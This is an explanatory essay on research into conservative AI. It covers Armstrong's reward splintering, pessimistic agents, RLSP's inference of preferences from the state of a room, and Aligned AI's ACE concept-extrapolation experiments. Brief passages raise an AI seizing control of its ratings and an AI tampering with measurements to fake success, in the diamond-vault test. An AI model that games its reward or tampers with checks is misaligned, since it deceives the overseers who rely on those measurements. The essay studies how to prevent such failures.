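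Armstrong argues in *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* that there is no principled way to choose q. At the extremes the agent either maximises its reward or acts at random, but nobody knows what happens in between without a full account of what people want. A q that works in one possible world may be disastrous in another. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes measuring how reliable the AI's version of the goal is and deriving q from that. This would help in familiar situations, but a reliability measurement normally holds only for situations like those in which it was taken, which don't include the acid bath.

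*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised, pessimistic agent. The agent has many models of how the world works and how it earns reward, and it assigns each a probability. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, scores each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models gives it, and picks the plan with the highest score. It hands over to a human mentor when it estimates that the mentor would do sufficiently better.

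They proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that it asks for help ever more rarely. They also proved that, for any event below a chosen level of complexity, a high enough β makes it as likely as the designer wishes that the agent will never be the first to cause it. Nobody has to define the bad events in advance, but the proof applies equally to good ones. If the mentor has never used acid or a laser, an agent with a high enough β will probably avoid both.

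The proof assumes that one of the agent's models is true, and building the agent would take far too much computation. In a post about the paper, Cohen adds that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human. Armstrong finds β even harder to interpret than q. He asks what a cautious AI should do if it finds a red button connected to nuclear weapons. The answer depends on whether the button starts a launch or cancels one, and β has no bearing on that.

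Inverse Reward Design treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environment. Many other reward functions would fit that evidence, so the AI considers them all. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, describes the method's standard example in a comment on Cohen's post. A robot encounters lava, which it has never seen before, and infers only that the reward for crossing it is uncertain. The average reward over all the possibilities is still zero, so the robot avoids the lava only if it also plans for bad outcomes. Inverse Reward Design has it plan for the worst of the possible reward functions. Armstrong considers this maximally conservative and wants an AI that can gradually relax.

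The Arbital article on conservative concepts, an idea associated with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, approaches the problem through definitions. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept, and 4, 14 and 28 aren't. "Odd numbers" fits, but so does "odd numbers between 3 and 19", which is almost as simple and includes far fewer unknown cases. An AI that learned about burritos this way would stay close to the ones it had seen, none of which were poisonous. The level of caution again depends on a number. In the comments, one reader proposes a formula in which wrongly accepting something counts 100 times as much as wrongly rejecting it, but doesn't explain the choice of 100.

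The article also suggests that the AI could show the user the unusual steps in a plan before acting. This is close to Armstrong's idea of learning permissions, and would let a surgeon approve the laser without approving everything else new. The method depends on the user understanding what each step will do.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) doubted that such caution needed separate work. He argued that if some process can reliably judge burritos, an AI optimizing for a good rating will learn to make things that are definitely burritos. The judge could also be much more powerful than the AI, because it would need to check only about 1% of the results. Yudkowsky asked in reply what would stop the AI from seizing control of the ratings, or from using a poison that the judge's builders didn't know about. If Christiano is right, Armstrong's surgeon mainly needs to be scored on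 something better than the number of cancer cells, and the preserved features are just a stopgap. But Christiano called building a strong enough judge the biggest open problem for his approach.

### Caution where the goal is ambiguous

Armstrong instead proposes making the AI cautious when its goal becomes ambiguous. The second post in his 2020 series describes an AI that learned to walk through a maze to a red door, which was the only red thing there. In a new maze, the door is blue and a window is red. The AI may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, since both goals led to the same object in the first maze. If it can ask which goal was intended, it should, even if asking has some downside. Otherwise, it should visit both the door and the window.

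He calls this the splintering of a reward function, by analogy with model splintering. When the learned reward has several natural readings that disagree about a new situation, the AI should become conservative, and very conservative if they disagree a lot. For the surgeon, two such readings are "few cancer cells" and "a living patient with few cancer cells". They agree about the scalpel and the laser but disagree completely about the acid. The AI can therefore use the laser freely and avoid the acid, without anyone having to find the right α.

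The difficulty is in defining "natural". "Few cancer cells after an operation with a scalpel" also fits everything the AI has seen, and on that reading the laser is as doubtful as the acid. The AI has to dismiss such readings as contrived, and Armstrong admits that his definition relies on loose terms such as "simply" and "approximately equal". Choosing how contrived a reading may be also determines how cautious the AI is. This still seems easier than choosing α or q, since people can compare two readings and judge which is more contrived.

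An AI that detects ambiguity also needs a way to respond to it. In *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs modelled on the brain, imagined a circuit that detects when an AI is confused. The cause could be a serious case of model splintering or a harmless misunderstanding about proteins, and Byrnes wasn't sure what the AI should do next. He suggested watching for confusion about a few critical things, such as corrections from a supervisor.

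Koen Holtman, a researcher who commented on Armstrong's work, thought measures of uncertainty were very good at preventing many kinds of failure but would not reveal every danger in time. He also pointed out that an AI can fail even when its model of the world hasn't changed. If it learns to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs, it may go by colour, and will then call a white cat a dog while using the same features as before.

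Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree, and that he mainly wanted the AI to handle such situations on its own, ideally without anyone switching it off. That aim is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Holtman's doubt, because the AI has to notice at least a little ambiguity before it can respond. An AI surgeon with no feature for whether the patient is alive would see only one reading of its goal, and the acid would fully satisfy that reading.

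## Is this different from learning human values, and what came of it?

An AI that learns what to preserve by watching how people live is learning something about what they want. In the comments on *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, Rohin Shah asked how the plan would differ from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from how it behaves. He pointed out that he and his colleagues had already inferred a person's preferences from the state of a room and added them to a robot's task. Armstrong replied that this was very relevant and that he wanted to see how far such approaches could go, but he didn't name a difference. In the post, he describes the project as somewhat related to learning values, if the status quo contains information about what people prefer.

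### What an intact vase tells a robot

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine a robot that enters a room where Alice has been going about her business. She asks it to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is fragile, so if Alice hadn't cared about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

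Suppose she has crossed the room ten times (the numbers are invented). If she doesn't care about the vase and hits it on half of her crossings, the chance that it is still intact is 1 in 1,024. If she cares and avoids it 99% of the time, the chance is about 90%. The intact vase is therefore strong evidence that she cares, since it is more than 900 times as likely if she does. The carpet would look the same whether or not she likes walking on it, so the robot learns almost nothing about that preference.

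The researchers' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), does this for every possible history of the room. They give it a list of features, a model of how the world works and the number of steps Alice has taken. It treats her reward as a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights θ, and assumes that she picks action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

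Q(s, a) is the total value she can expect after taking that action, and V(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action worth 2 more than another is about 7.4 times as likely, so Alice nearly always avoids serious mistakes but often makes small ones. For each θ, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end with the room in the state the robot found it. It then searches for the θ that makes that state most likely. The robot's final reward is Alice's inferred reward plus λ times the reward for its task.

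The team compared RLSP with three other agents in small grid worlds. One had only the task reward, one received a penalty for any change to the listed features, and one used relative reachability.

| Test | Task reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train in the way | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
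| Apples to pick, no task reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, task rewards a running train | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, task doesn't mention it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the second test, the agent penalized for any change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. The battery tests come closest to Armstrong's complaint about impact measures. Alice had started with two batteries, and when the robot arrived, one was left and the train was running. RLSP inferred that she wanted the train to run and used the last battery to keep it going. The two agents with penalties treated using the battery like any other side effect.

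RLSP failed the final test because Alice would never have gone near that vase, so the intact vase was no evidence of her preferences. When the researchers withheld her starting point, the algorithm also considered routes that passed the vase, and the robot did not break it.

The researchers designed these worlds to demonstrate the idea, and they tuned λ for each method. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended the method to physics simulations, where listing every history is impossible. The extended method starts from the observed state and simulates backwards. It recovered fairly good performance on the original task from a few observed states.

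### Counting or explaining

Both methods need a good list of features, and both assume that people have left the world in a decent state. They also share a drawback that Shah calls "status quo bias" in his doctoral thesis, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. The inferred reward strongly favours the world as it is, so a designer has to combine it with something else before the robot will change anything. Armstrong's overcautious surgeon has the same problem.

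The main difference is that Armstrong's AI would count how often vases are intact, while RLSP tries to explain why a particular vase is intact. An explanation can help with common harms such as damp flats. If the algorithm knows that damp gets in on its own and that repairs are expensive, it doesn't have to conclude that the tenants like the damp. According to Shah, an AI that lacks such knowledge and simply preserves common patterns might stop people from putting warning signs near cliffs, because most cliffs don't have any.

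*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* notes that if Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, it is hard to infer how clean he would like it to be. The algorithm also needs an accurate model of the world. If the model leaves out the fact that dust settles on vases by itself, the algorithm may infer that Alice wants hers dusty.

Counting does better where people's actions reveal nothing. An AI that had seen many rooms would protect the vase in the final test, regardless of where Alice walked, because vases are usually intact. In a more important case, which Shah and colleagues mention, people want oxygen in the atmosphere but didn't put it there, so RLSP wouldn't infer that they care about it. Armstrong's AI would preserve the oxygen as long as it was on the list of features, because oxygen has always been there. This difference could matter a great deal for an AI able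 to change the atmosphere, though it hardly matters for a household robot.

The two methods might work well together. Shah and colleagues suggest separating Alice's errands from general conditions such as "don't break vases". One way would be to study an environment shaped by several people with different goals, since only the errands would vary from person to person. Armstrong's simulated worlds, with many agents doing different things in copies of the same place, could provide such data.

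### Why behaviour isn't enough

Armstrong had a deeper reason to be wary of inferring what people want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and many different pairs of p and R produce the same behaviour.

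A woman who always orders sushi and never soup may like sushi and be good at getting what she likes. She may instead prefer soup but always choose the opposite of what she wants. Or she may have no preference and order sushi out of habit. An AI designed to satisfy her preferences would bring sushi in the first case, soup in the second and either in the third. Asking her doesn't settle which explanation is right, because her answer is also behaviour, and a person who always acts against her own wishes would give the wrong answer too.

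The second explanation sounds absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the AI can't rule it out by choosing the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. The "habit" explanation adds almost nothing to that, and neither does one in which the person wants exactly whatever they do. A realistic account, with wants, biases and lapses of memory, needs a longer program. Reversing that account, so that the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way, makes the program hardly any longer. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the realistic account is the shortest.

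If the AI pursues the wrong reward function, the loss could be at least half as large as the worst possible one, and nothing in the behaviour it observes rules this out. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to supply "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, because observation alone cannot provide them.

The state of a room contains even less information than the behaviour that produced it. An intact vase is consistent with an Alice who likes vases, but also with an Alice who hates them and keeps failing to break them. RLSP infers the first because it assumes that she plans well apart from random mistakes. Shah told AXRP (2020) that inverse reinforcement learning techniques had assumed people act optimally, which is "clearly false". RLSP's assumption is weaker, but it still doesn't allow for systematic mistakes.

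Armstrong's plan avoids the problem at first because it doesn't separate people's wants from their planning. The AI preserves the intact vases whatever the reason for them. But the plan makes its own normative assumption, that the world is going adequately. This is weaker than assuming that people choose well, and the AI can learn less from it. The surgeon can learn that patients usually have some pain after an operation and that this is adequate, but that doesn't imply that less pain would be better. Once the AI starts to relax, it has to know which changes people would welcome, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies again.

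### How much of human values does it need?

Armstrong had also tried to answer the larger question in a 2019 research agenda, which the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The agenda starts from partial preferences. A person has a partial preference when, in their own mental model, they prefer one situation to another that differs in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. These preferences give the AI evidence of how people think as well as how they behave. The AI would find them partly by asking short hypothetical questions that disturb the person as little as possible. It would then extend them to other situations, weight them and add them up into a single utility function, a rule that ranks every possible world. People's preferences about their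 own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, would adjust the weights. Armstrong gave this approach at least a 10% chance of making a safe AI possible.

One reader objected that he valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong said this problem belonged to an earlier part of the agenda, which connects mental symbols to things in the world, and agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet solve it.

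An AI that preserves features can put off this sort of question. To leave people's lives roughly as they are, it needs to know how the features normally behave and that this is tolerable. It doesn't need a theory of which machines are conscious, or a way to rank a world of poets against a world of athletes. In 2021, Armstrong hoped to get some useful work done without a complete utility function. This seems a sound reason to try preserving features first, though each permission to change something requires the AI to learn a small part of what people value. An AI surgeon that is allowed to reduce pain needs to know something about pain, but it still doesn't need a complete utility function.

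### From side effects to concepts

A search in December 2026 found no published run of the sushi and vase project, though one could exist under another name or be unpublished. Armstrong himself worked on concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept or goal to situations where it has become ambiguous. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gives the example of temperature. The everyday idea of hot and cold has developed into at least two concepts, a quantity in physics and a feeling that neuroscientists study, and they don't always agree.

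Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, his colleague at Aligned AI, argued that this could repair impact measures. Attainable utility preservation limits an agent's power and side effects in ordinary situations, but not in unusual ones. An AI that could extend the idea of a side effect to a new situation would continue to avoid side effects even after the formula stopped measuring them. This is true almost by definition, but getting an AI to extend the idea this way remains unsolved. Armstrong told AXRP that no theory showed it was possible or impossible, and that the question was much more experimental than theoretical.

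The firm's first experiments used pictures. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an old story about a tank detector that had learned to detect the weather instead. They trained an image classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and forests photographed on dark ones. It sorted the training pictures perfectly but did badly on new ones, because it had learned brightness. Their algorithm used unlabelled pictures to find a second explanation of the same labels. A person could then tell the explanations apart by looking at only two images for which they gave different labels.

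Aligned AI's next test used CoinRun, a platform game. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. Ordinary agents learn to go right, and when the coin is somewhere else they often run past it. The firm's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) explored new levels without reward and found both goals. A "prudent" agent then pursued both, much as Armstrong had recommended for the maze with the blue door and the red window. In another version, a person had to choose which of two images deserved the high reward.

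The firm compared these agents with one that moved and jumped to the right at random. The standard agent did only a little better than the random one. Compared with the standard agent, the prudent agent beat the random one by twice as much, and the agent that asked a person beat it by more than four times as much. One answer was enough here because there were only two candidates, and a picture could show the difference between them.

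Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) explain the method and test it more thoroughly in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They train two classifiers together. Both must give the right answer on the labelled examples, where two concepts, such as the type of bird and its background, go together. The algorithm then finds the unlabelled examples on which the classifiers already disagree most, and trains them to disagree more confidently on only those examples. The designer has to estimate the minimum share of new examples on which the concepts differ.

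ACE's performance depended on that estimate. The researchers tried six sets of images and text in which the concepts always matched in training but differed in 10% to 100% of cases afterwards. With the estimate at 10%, ACE beat the other methods when the true share was 10%, but its advantage shrank as the share rose. With the estimate at 50%, it beat them whenever the true share was at least 50% and did poorly below that. The researchers also used the correct test answers to decide which classifier had learned which concept, which would otherwise require some human labels.

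They also used a standard set of bird pictures in which a few training examples do break the pattern, such as a waterbird on land. The methods received labels only for the birds:

| Method | Bird type correct | Background correct | Bird type correct in the hardest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| DivDis, an earlier method | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, estimate at 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
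| ACE, estimate at 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

The 90.7% is the most interesting figure because one of ACE's classifiers learned to recognise backgrounds that nobody had labelled. ACE's lead over DivDis on birds is small enough to be due to chance.

A third experiment is closer to AI safety. Several measurements are meant to show whether something good has happened, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault, but an AI may have tampered with them. The task is to tell real successes from faked ones. On both datasets ACE beat DivDis and the simpler methods, but a specialised method that looks for traces of tampering did best, scoring 0.985 and 0.961, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. ACE came within 0.01 of that method on the diamond data without using the suspect measurements, so it might still be useful against an AI that never left traces of a failed attempt.

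All of these experiments test whether a system can find more than one interpretation of its training data, an ability Armstrong's AI would need to relax safely. None of them measures side effects. For example, the CoinRun agents could have destroyed everything else in the level without losing points.

Daniels and colleagues also warn that the two classifiers may disagree about something irrelevant while both still fit the labelled examples. And ACE needs unlabelled examples in which the concepts separate. For the surgeon, these would be patients who have few cancer cells left but are dead. Hospital records include such patients, because some die of an infection after a successful operation. From those records the AI might learn that "few cancer cells" and "a living patient with few cancer cells" are different goals before it considers the acid bath. It might equally learn to separate patients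 who had an infection from those who didn't, which wouldn't rule out the acid bath.
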